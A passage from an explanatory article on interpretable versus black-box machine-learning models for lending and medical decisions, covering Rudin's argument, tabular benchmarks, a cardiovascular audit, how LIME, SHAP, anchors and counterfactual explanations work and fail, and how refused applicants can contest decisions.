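Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions a deployer should use a glass-box model rather than explain a black-box one, partly because post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the model. Rudin also argues that if a black-box model and its explanation disagree with common sense, staff have two models to troubleshoot. Staff also find it hard to adjust a score for a fact that was not among the model's inputs, as judges do with COMPAS.

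Rudin argues that there is largely no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared fields. She cites a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model of credit default and then explain it. Glass-box models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. The three-rule arrest list was also about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, but Rudin thinks COMPAS would itself be a glass-box model if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but it shows little about what complex models can do.

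Rudin explains these results by noting that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, because datasets are finite and noisy. Researchers call the models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin suspects that it often is large, because methods as different as random forests and neural networks regularly reach similar accuracy.

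This argument gives a deployer good reason to look for an accurate glass-box model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset. It also suggests comparing several very different methods as a test. If they score about the same, a simple model is likely to do so too. If one is far ahead, there may be no simple model that comes close to it.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought large improvements. This is a strong reason to fit a glass-box model first, but a weaker reason to deploy one, because a black-box model can also learn from the reprocessed data.

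Rudin proposes two policies. The stricter one would ban a black-box model from certain high-stakes uses if an equally accurate glass-box model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate the glass-box alternatives were, and it would be easier to enforce because a regulator would not have to decide what counts as equally accurate.

### Accuracy lost is harm done

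A less accurate model makes more mistakes, and those mistakes harm people whether or not anyone can read the model. On one of the pneumonia project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. Out of 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network would rank about 14 the wrong way round and logistic regression about 23. Some of those extra errors could have led to very sick patients being sent home. Nobody knows whether those errors would have harmed more patients than faults hidden in the network.

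This objection is sound where the gap is real, but with modern glass-box models the gap is often much smaller than nine points. On the second pneumonia dataset, the additive model with pair terms had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

Recent comparisons with XGBoost show similar results. Liyanage and Thayasivam list AUCs of 0.928 for EBM and 0.927 for XGBoost on predicting income, 0.981 for both on card fraud, and 0.898 for EBM and 0.851 for XGBoost on heart disease. They took these figures from the documentation of the software package that provides EBMs, which is not a neutral source. In credit scoring, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) independently found that EBM performed at least as well as XGBoost. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015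 benchmark in which models that combine many others gained three to five AUC points. A lender still using a simple scorecard might therefore gain accuracy by switching to an EBM.

TabArena, the broadest test, is less favourable to glass-box models. It is a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, with a leaderboard that researchers keep updating. EBM was already behind the best boosted trees when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark. Since then, tabular foundation models have moved well ahead of both. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, they predict the remaining rows without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) prints the leaderboard as of November 2026.

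| Method | Type | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| TabICL | Earlier foundation model | 1,303 | 19.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Glass box | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| TabPFN v2 | Earlier foundation model | 1,246 | 20.9% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | Glass box | 988 | 33.8% |

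Elo, borrowed from chess, measures how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for each loss. On this scale, CatBoost should beat EBM on about 70% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat EBM on about 97%. Elo ignores the margin of each win. Improvability measures the average percentage by which using the best method on each dataset would reduce a given method's error.

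By a rough calculation from the last column, EBM's error is about 5% higher than CatBoost's and 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. If error means one minus AUC, then on a task where CatBoost scores 0.80, EBM would score about 0.79 and TabPFN-3.5 about 0.82. The loss is small against boosted trees but noticeable against the newest foundation models. *TabTune* (2025) likewise reported that foundation models were typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees.

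These results weaken Rudin's general claim. Her Rashomon set contains the models within a given margin of the best boosted trees. If a more accurate method becomes the reference instead, fewer models fall within the margin, and some simple ones may drop out. But an average over 51 datasets doesn't show whether a simple model can match the best one on a particular dataset. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Benchmarks also keep their data fixed, so they don't measure any gain from reading a model to find and fix problems in the data.

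A deployer should try more than one glass-box family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were predictably the best at predicting quantities. The ranking was harder to predict for sorting cases into classes, as in a loan decision. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

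### The cardiovascular audit

A difference in accuracy between two models can be much smaller than an error that affects both. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could identify which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. Published studies regularly report an AUC of about 0.89 for models of this kind of data.

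Two of the 39 inputs revealed much of the answer, a problem researchers call target leakage. One recorded whether a doctor had already diagnosed angina or coronary heart disease, and the other whether the person had had a chest scan. Such diagnoses and scans often follow from heart trouble, so these inputs would be of little use in screening people whose condition is still undiagnosed.

| Model | AUC with all 39 inputs | AUC without the two leaked inputs |
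|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, after which the best and worst of the ten differed by only 0.0045. Removing previous strokes as an input too lowered scores by up to another 0.009. With only the 15 inputs that people could report about themselves, every model scored about 0.82. Before running the comparison, the researchers decided to treat a shortfall of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and EBM met that standard against every other model. EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes. When the researchers applied the models unchanged to the next year's survey, no model's score fell by more than 0.002.

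Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency "cost nothing measurable". That is true for this survey, but even plain logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, so these data apparently contain little that only a complex model can use. Rudin's argument is strongest in that situation. The two foundation models in the audit are also old and rank close to EBM on the November leaderboard, far below TabPFN-3.5, so we can't tell from the audit whether the current leaders would have done better.

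Some faults did not depend on the type of model. At the chosen screening threshold, EBM detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Editing EBM's curves and starting values reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Setting a different threshold for each sex worked about as well and can also be done with XGBoost. Deleting the terms that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Closing the gap also made the share of positive results that were correct differ more between men and women.

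EBM's probabilities were also badly wrong at first. The researchers had given the rare heart-attack cases extra weight in training, which inflated everyone's estimated risk until they corrected it. A person could have read every term in the model and still got the wrong estimate of their own risk.

The audit also used EBM to check post-hoc explanations. Since EBM's contributions are known exactly, the researchers could rank its inputs by true importance and see whether SHAP and LIME recovered the ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, so it put roughly one pair of inputs in five in the wrong order. About six of the ten inputs that LIME ranked highest were in the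 true top ten.

This is a poor result for LIME, especially on a model simple enough to print. For KernelSHAP, it is more a warning about using too few samples. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, scored 0.88 when the researchers applied it to XGBoost and compared the result with EBM's ranking. That figure is harder to interpret because XGBoost may use the inputs differently from EBM. All these rankings cover the whole population, so they don't show how often either method would give the wrong reasons for an individual patient's prediction.

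### Images, free text and general-purpose assistants

The methods described so far are for data in a table, where each column has a meaning. A curve for each pixel in an X-ray would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. One identifies a sparrow by matching its head and throat to those of known sparrows, and is about as accurate as an ordinary network. It is more readable than most image models because a person can see which parts it matched, but no one can follow how it calculates how similar they are.

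The asthma problem also occurs with images. Rudin cites a medical network that used the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which described the equipment, not the patient's lungs. An additive model fitted to a table would have shown such an input by name.

When the input is free text, a deployer can sometimes still use a glass-box model for the last step. Caruana and colleagues included summaries of doctors' notes among the inputs to an additive model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A bank could similarly use a language model to extract an applicant's job and salary from a letter, then pass them to a glass-box model. Staff would have to check samples of the extracted facts against the letters, because the glass-box model would use a wrong salary as if it were correct.

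No glass-box model can do the work of a general-purpose assistant, which has to answer almost any question in ordinary language. Afroogh and colleagues add that large models learn from less controlled data, which makes their behaviour harder to account for. That leaves the deployer to decide whether the task needs an assistant at all. A lender may well need one to answer customers' questions about a mortgage, but not to decide who gets the mortgage, because that decision uses a table of facts on which a glass-box model can compete with a black-box one.

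### How glass-box models mislead

The hospital readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read through. Caruana and colleagues sorted each patient's terms by size and found that often fewer than 100 mattered for a given patient. Sorting helps a doctor with one patient but not an auditor who has to approve the whole model. Removing inputs is better where it works. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cut data from the lender Lending Club from 86 inputs to ten without losing much accuracy.

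Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem. Suppose total debt and card balance always rise and fall together. A model can subtract 0.9 for debt and nothing for the balance, or 0.45 for each, and every applicant gets the same score either way. The refusal letters would give different reasons, though each would accurately describe its model. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describes several forms of this ambiguity and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or fit for safety-critical use. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. Rudin relies on there being many good models, but this also makes any one model's reasons partly a matter of choice. A lender can check for this by refitting the model on different samples and with one of each correlated pair left out.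 If the main reasons for refusals keep changing, the lender should merge or drop inputs before writing any letters.

People also tend to assume the curves show causes, as they do with the weights in a points table. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity, and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second. They also accept that the second jump may be an accident of the data. The curve can't show which explanation is right.

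### Fitting both and pricing the gap

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity in stages, measuring the gain from each stage. A deployer with tabular data can do this as follows.

1. Remove every input that the organisation would not have at the moment of decision, or that is a result of the outcome. Someone who knows the field has to do this, because leaked inputs improve every test score.
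2. Fit a points table or short tree, then an EBM. Have the same person read them, looking for asthma-like patterns and odd codes for missing values, and repair the data.
3. Fit well-tuned boosted trees and a current tabular foundation model to the repaired data.
4. Compare all of them on cases that none has seen, preferably from a later year, and repeat the comparison on several samples. Decide beforehand how small a gap is too small to matter.
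5. Turn any remaining gap into numbers of mistakes at the threshold the organisation will actually use, and put a price on each kind.

Suppose a lender tests two models on 10,000 past loans and gets these results.

| Mistake | Glass-box model | Black-box model | Cost to the lender of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses someone who repaid | 620 | 600 | £500 |
| Approves someone who defaulted | 410 | 380 | £4,000 |

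The black-box model avoids 20 mistakes of the first kind and 30 of the second, saving the lender £130,000 per 10,000 loans. From this the lender must subtract the cost of computing and checking explanations, handling disputes over them, and searching for faults that it could have seen directly in the glass-box model. It should also count what the mistakes cost its customers, since a good borrower who is refused may lose far more than £500. Records of past loans understate the number of good borrowers refused, because the lender never learned whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

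If the gap is within the margin or costs less than the extra work, the lender should use the glass-box model. If the gap is large, the lender should first try to close it by adding pair terms or better inputs. If the gap persists, it can justify the black-box model, provided the lender keeps the comparison on file for its regulator and budgets for explaining individual decisions after the fact.

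## Explaining one decision of a black-box model

To explain why a black-box model refused an applicant, a lender runs the model on altered versions of the application and records how the output changes. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations all work this way, but they give different information about the decision. A reader who confuses one kind of explanation with another can draw a false conclusion even when the software has worked correctly.

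A very small model illustrates this. Suppose it approves an application (output 1) only if the applicant has both a high income and long job tenure, and refuses everyone else (output 0). Half the population has a high income, half has long tenure, and the two are independent, so the model approves a quarter of people. The applicant in this example has neither a high income nor long tenure. A model this simple doesn't need a post-hoc explanation, but because its rule is visible, anyone can check each explanation against it.

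### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain a single prediction of any model. The program makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a short linear model to the results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

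Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z stands for each altered copy in turn, f is the black box, and Ω(g) is a penalty for length. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the applicant. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

That choice changes the explanation even for the small lending model. Suppose LIME draws the four kinds of applicant equally often. If a copy that differs in one fact counts a quarter as much as an exact copy, and one that differs in both counts a sixteenth as much, the best-fitting line adds 0.2 for a high income and 0.2 for long tenure. If all copies count equally, it adds 0.5 for each. Both lines wrongly predict that raising income alone would raise the output.

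Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggested estimating how well the line fits the sampled copies and showing users the estimate. With equal weights, the line above is off by 0.25 for every kind of applicant, so a lender could warn users by printing this error beside the coefficients.

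The case for LIME is stronger when it is used to find faults. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a model that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. A developer can act on that finding without knowing exactly how much the word influenced the model.

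### SHAP

SHAP starts from the model's average output over a reference population, called the base value, and divides the difference between that and the applicant's output among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where Shapley values share out a team's winnings among its players. The value for input j is

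φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j, and d is the number of inputs. v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The second bracket is the change in that average when j takes the applicant's value too. This change depends on which inputs come before j, so the formula averages it over every possible order. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

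For the applicant with neither a high income nor long tenure, the base value is 0.25. If income is fixed first, at "low", the average falls to 0, a change of −0.25. If tenure is fixed first, the average is already 0 and fixing income changes nothing. Income's value is the mean of these two changes, −0.125. Tenure gets the same value by the same steps, and the total is 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0, the model's output.

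Raising income alone changes nothing, as the second row of this table shows, but an applicant could easily take the explanation to mean that a higher income would make up half of the shortfall.

| Applicant | Output | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, short tenure | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| High income, short tenure | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Low income, long tenure | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
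| High income, long tenure | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The values must add up to the output. An absent input must get zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its value must not fall. These conditions are sensible for dividing up a number, but they don't concern what would happen if the applicant changed something.

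The values also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compares this applicant only with people it approved, income and tenure each get −0.5. If it compares her only with other low-income applicants, none of whom the model approves, each gets 0. A letter based on SHAP should therefore name the comparison group.

A model with 30 inputs has over a billion sets J, so most programs estimate the values from a sample of these sets. KernelSHAP holds some inputs fixed and varies the others by splicing the applicant's data into other people's records, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes. Splicing ignores the links between inputs, so it can produce a record of a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data contains no such person, but the model's output for that record still affects the explanation.

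### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are enough to keep the model's decision the same when other details of the application change. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) measures each rule by its precision, the share of applications satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant, and its coverage, the share of all applications to which the rule applies. The user sets a minimum precision, which was 95% in the paper's examples.

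The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It runs the model on sampled applications that satisfy each candidate rule, taking more samples where the leading candidates are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best and extends them in the same way. Among the rules that very probably reach the minimum precision, it returns the one with the widest coverage.

For the small lending model, the rules "if tenure is short, refuse" and "if income is low, refuse" each have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%, so the program could return either. The tenure rule would be useful to the applicant because it shows that a higher income won't help while her tenure is short. The income rule would be easier to misread, since she might think a higher income would be enough.

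On the Lending Club data, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, which led the model to predict a bad loan. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied one explanation to new cases. On this data, users with an anchor correctly predicted the model's output for 97% to nearly 100% of the cases it covered, which were 17% to 29% of the total. Users who applied a linear explanation from LIME to every new case were right 77% to 80% of the time. This comparison favours anchors, because the LIME users never abstained. When they were allowed to abstain enough to match the anchors' precision, LIME covered fewer cases than anchors on the lending data but more on a dataset about salaries.

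Anchors become long when a case is close to the model's dividing line. The model gave one man a 57% chance of a high salary, and the rule for his case had nine conditions, including that he was white, male and married. The rule applies to very few other people, but its length is a useful sign that the decision was close.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

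λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d is the distance from the real application x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This puts pounds and years on a common scale, and it tends to change only a few inputs.

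Their experiment shows how much the distance measure matters. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the program looked for changes that would bring the prediction up to the class average. With both unscaled and scaled distances, it proposed changing the student's race to white. The unscaled version also proposed a grade average of 5.3, above the usual US maximum of 4.0, while the scaled version proposed 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

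If a counterfactual changes the applicant's race, that is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual shows only one way to get a different result, so race may have affected the prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, since a single one might list only facts that the applicant can't change.

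The counterfactual for the small lending model is that both income and tenure must change to reverse the decision, which the SHAP values did not show. The lender can confirm this by running the model three times, changing income alone, then tenure alone, then both. But the counterfactual covers only the model's inputs, not how changing one affects the other in the applicant's life. If she raises her income by taking a better-paid job, for example, her tenure goes back to zero.

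| Method | Result for this applicant | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | High income +0.2, long tenure +0.2 | Roughly which inputs matter for similar applications, if the line fits them well |
| SHAP | Income −0.125, tenure −0.125 | How the gap between her output and the average divides among the inputs |
| Anchor | Short tenure is enough for a refusal | Changing anything else would (almost) never have helped |
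| Counterfactual | High income and long tenure lead to approval | This exact change would have reversed the decision |

### What one explanation reveals about other cases

People usually want more from an explanation than a statement about one application. An applicant who reads that £45,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £46,000 would have been too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) works out when an explanation supports any such conclusion.

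The definition starts from what the reader already knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. The candidates are all the models that fit this knowledge and give the applicant the output she received. The explanation rules out every candidate that would have come with a different explanation. It is *informative* if there is some chance of drawing a random group of other applicants for which at least one combination of outputs was possible under the original candidates but not under those that remain. Otherwise it is uninformative.

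By this definition, the reader learns nothing from the common methods about a model that could be arbitrarily complex. A reader who knows only that the lender uses some decision tree and that both SHAP values are −0.125 can't rule out any set of outputs for any ten other applicants. SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the ten people in a compartment too small to contain any such person, so some tree always gives the ten chosen outputs and the same two SHAP values. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

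An explanation becomes informative when the reader also knows a suitable limit on the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the output changes with each input at the applicant's values) | All differentiable models, even if their slopes have an upper limit | There is also a limit on how fast the slope can change |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | The tree's depth has a known limit |
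| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Always informative for trees |
| Counterfactual found by an ordinary search | Trees of any depth, and all continuous models | The depth has a known limit, or the output can change only so fast and the lender also reports the output at the counterfactual |
| Counterfactual with proof that no smaller change works | – | Always informative for these models |

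Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of the gradient method. The last row rarely applies in practice, because search programs find a nearby change without proving that it is the smallest.

The small lending model is a tree of depth two. Readers can learn something from its SHAP values about how it treats other people if they know that its depth is at most two, but not if they know only that it is a tree. The lender therefore has to give them the depth limit along with the explanation.

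The result for additive models also applies to glass-box models that are additive. SHAP recovers each curve's contribution exactly, measured from the curve's average, but this is still uninformative about other cases if the curves can take any shape. Knowing that an income of £30,000 subtracts 0.3 doesn't reveal the effect of £31,000 if the curve might jump in between. A list of contributions from a glass-box model is therefore no more informative about other cases than one from a black-box model. The advantage of the glass-box model is that its owner can print the whole curve.

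An explanation that is "uninformative" in this technical sense can still be true and useful. A tested counterfactual is true of one altered application, and that may be all the applicant needs. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs. Their theorems cover only what a reader can rule out with certainty and leave open whether many explanations together could make a conclusion probable.

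A limit is also not always very useful. A boosted model with 400 trees of depth three is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 1,200. That limit is enough for its SHAP values to count as informative, but the definition doesn't measure how informative they are. A constraint that higher income can never count against an applicant is more useful, because approval at £45,000 then guarantees approval at £46,000 for an otherwise identical applicant.

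### Disagreement, instability and manipulation

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Günther and colleagues' review of earlier studies describes results that differed widely between methods and depended strongly on their settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes that practitioners settle these conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods are designed to answer different questions. But a lender that chooses a method after seeing the results can select the most convenient reasons, so it should choose the method and its settings beforehand.

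Explanations can also change when nothing important about the case has changed. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that this sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain. Drawing more samples doesn't always fix this, as LIME's results in the cardiovascular audit showed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a comparison on synthetic data, but grouping a numerical input such as age into bands can alter SHAP values.

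*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that instability arises from the structure of these explanations, because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one, and that no improvement to a particular method will remove it. This argument fits LIME well, but it fits counterfactuals less well because they don't replace the model with a simpler one. An explanation should also change abruptly where the model does. Leonelli adds that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation, not the model. This is a serious problem if a lender's letter lists only weights, but less serious if the letter gives the recorded facts and a counterfactual that the lender has tested.

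A developer can deliberately manipulate explanations by exploiting the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP feed to the model. Suppose half of real applicants have both high income and long tenure, and the other half have neither. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only tenure then make the same decision about every real applicant. For an applicant with neither, SHAP gives −0.5 for income and 0 for tenure with the first model, and the reverse with the second. The difference comes entirely from spliced records that match no real person. A developer who wants the letters to give tenure as the reason can therefore change how the model treats these impossible applicants without changing any real decision. The same method would hide discrimination if the model used nationality instead of income.

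*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys studies in which researchers made SHAP and LIME conceal discriminatory models, and concludes that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model is fair. An auditor should therefore ask for access to the model and its past decisions. Discrimination is harder to hide when the auditor can compare results across thousands of real applicants, and Wachter and colleagues thought such large-scale statistical analysis was probably the best way to find systematic bias in any case.

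### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of post-hoc explanations. Its premise is that if explanations accurately describe how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to rebuild the model's outputs from them.

To do this with SHAP, they calculated the values for many people in the training data. For each input, they sorted the people into about 20 bands, averaged the SHAP values in each band and joined the averages into a curve. To predict the result for a new person, they read one number from each curve and added the numbers up. They fitted only the overall level to the outcome, so any success had to come from the explanations. They repeated this for four kinds of black-box model on 13 real datasets. The AUCs below measure prediction of the real outcome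 in the yes-or-no tasks.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer also measured how closely the rebuilt predictors followed the black box itself, using R², the share of the variation in its outputs that a predictor reproduces. SHAP reached 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When they shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, R² fell to −0.42, worse than guessing the average every time, so the intact curves did hold information about the model. The error in LIME's curves was mostly one of scale, and rescaling them raised its R² to 0.76.

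They conclude that their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use glass-box models for high-stakes decisions. They argue that an organisation can keep the accuracy of a black box and still learn nearly as much about the task from its explanations as from an additive model. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks SHAP values are noise. It also suggests that models trained on real data are often far simpler than the ones in Günther and colleagues' proofs.

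A high AUC for the rebuilt predictor doesn't show that the explanation of a single decision is right, because each curve averages the SHAP values of many people, while an applicant receives only her own. In the small lending model, the averages are −0.25 for a low income and +0.25 for a high one, and the same for short and long tenure. Added to the base value of 0.25, these give a rebuilt score of −0.25 for an applicant with neither a high income nor long tenure, 0.25 for an applicant with one, and 0.75 for an applicant with both. The rebuilt predictor has a perfect AUC of 1 for the model's decisions, because everyone the model approves ranks above everyone it refuses. Yet it implies that raising income alone would take an applicant with neither halfway to approval, when the model would still refuse her.

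Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between 0.917 and 0.900 to the effects of inputs in combination, which separate curves can't express. A lender that chooses a black box for its extra accuracy is choosing it for the behaviour that these explanations leave out. If the lender is satisfied with what the curves convey, it could fit the additive model directly and get a slightly higher AUC than the curves achieve. The study also left out one dataset on which a related method failed so badly with one model that the result dominated the averages. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that this removed evidence of the kind of failure their theory predicts.

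The paper's last experiment is useful to anyone buying explanation software, because suppliers may quote a quality score for their product. It tested six such scores by spoiling explanations by known amounts and checking whether each score rated the intact version as better.

| Quality score | What it rewards | Preferred the intact explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | The output moves in line with the listed contributions when average values replace some inputs | 98% |
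| Rebuilt predictor's R² | The explanations reproduce the model's outputs | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | The explanation changes little when the input changes slightly | 96% |
| Infidelity | The explanation predicts the effect of small random changes | 74% overall, 35% for shuffled curves |
| Sparseness | A few inputs get most of the weight | 35% |
| Complexity | The weight is concentrated, not spread out | 32% |

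A coin toss would score 50%. Short, concentrated explanations are easier to read, but that isn't evidence that they are true.

### Checks before sending an explanation

The lender should first repeat the explanation, perhaps 20 times, with new random samples. Some versions of SHAP for tree models give the same result every time, so with those the lender should also vary the reference population. If the main reasons keep changing, the lender can increase the number of samples. If they still change, it should leave the unstable reasons out of the letter.

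The lender should then change the input by amounts too small to matter to a loan officer, such as £100 of income or one month of tenure. The decision and the main reasons should stay the same. If only the reasons change, the lender should check what the model outputs for similar applicants before choosing what to write. If the decision changes, the case is borderline and a person should review it.

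The lender should test every counterfactual on the model that made the decision, not a copy or an approximation, and with the same rounding and credit limits. It should also test values slightly beyond the proposed ones, because approval at £45,000 may not extend to £45,500. Changing each listed reason by itself is also useful. For the small lending model, this shows that neither income nor tenure is enough alone, which repeating the SHAP calculation would not reveal.

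Finally, the lender should report how stable the explanation was. The regulator's file should include the method, its settings, the comparison group, the number of runs and how often each reason stayed among the main ones. For a LIME explanation, it should also include the error of the linear fit. The applicant needs only the result, in words such as "Your income and your time in your job were both too low. Changing only one of them would not have changed our decision." If no reason passes the checks, the lender doesn't know why its model refused this person, and a loan officer should decide the application without the score.

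## Letting people correct or overturn a decision

A refused applicant who has a reliable explanation can either accept the decision or dispute it. In the earlier example, an additive model gave a woman a 45% chance of repaying, below the lender's limit of 50%. Her debt subtracted 0.9 from the log-odds and a missed payment subtracted 0.8. If she accepts the refusal, she can pay off some of the debt. Once the debt subtracts only 0.6, the estimate rises to 52% and a new application would succeed. This is called recourse, the steps a person can take to get a different decision next time, assuming the present one was correct.

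If the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, the applicant would have nothing to change. Following advice to pay off debt would cost her money because of the lender's mistake. She would need to show the refusal was wrong and have the lender reverse it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a single counterfactual can't both advise an applicant on recourse and help her dispute a decision. Advice on recourse has to name things she can change, while a dispute often depends on things she can't, such as her age or race. Recourse also assumes that the lender and applicant are cooperating. In a dispute, the lender may prefer that she never finds an error, since it could lead to a liability claim. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to send can choose a true one that gives her no grounds for complaint.

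### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a loan decision by the lender's own aims, which are to approve people who will repay and refuse people who won't. A decision that achieves this is *normatively correct*. Nobody can know in advance who will repay, so the lender sets a limit on the risk it will take. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it applies that limit to the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's characteristics. The actual decision relies on an estimate of that chance and on whatever data the lender has on file.

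| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x is her true data, and x̃ is the data on file. The true share of people with data x who repay is p(x), the model's estimate of that share is p̂, and the limit is τ.

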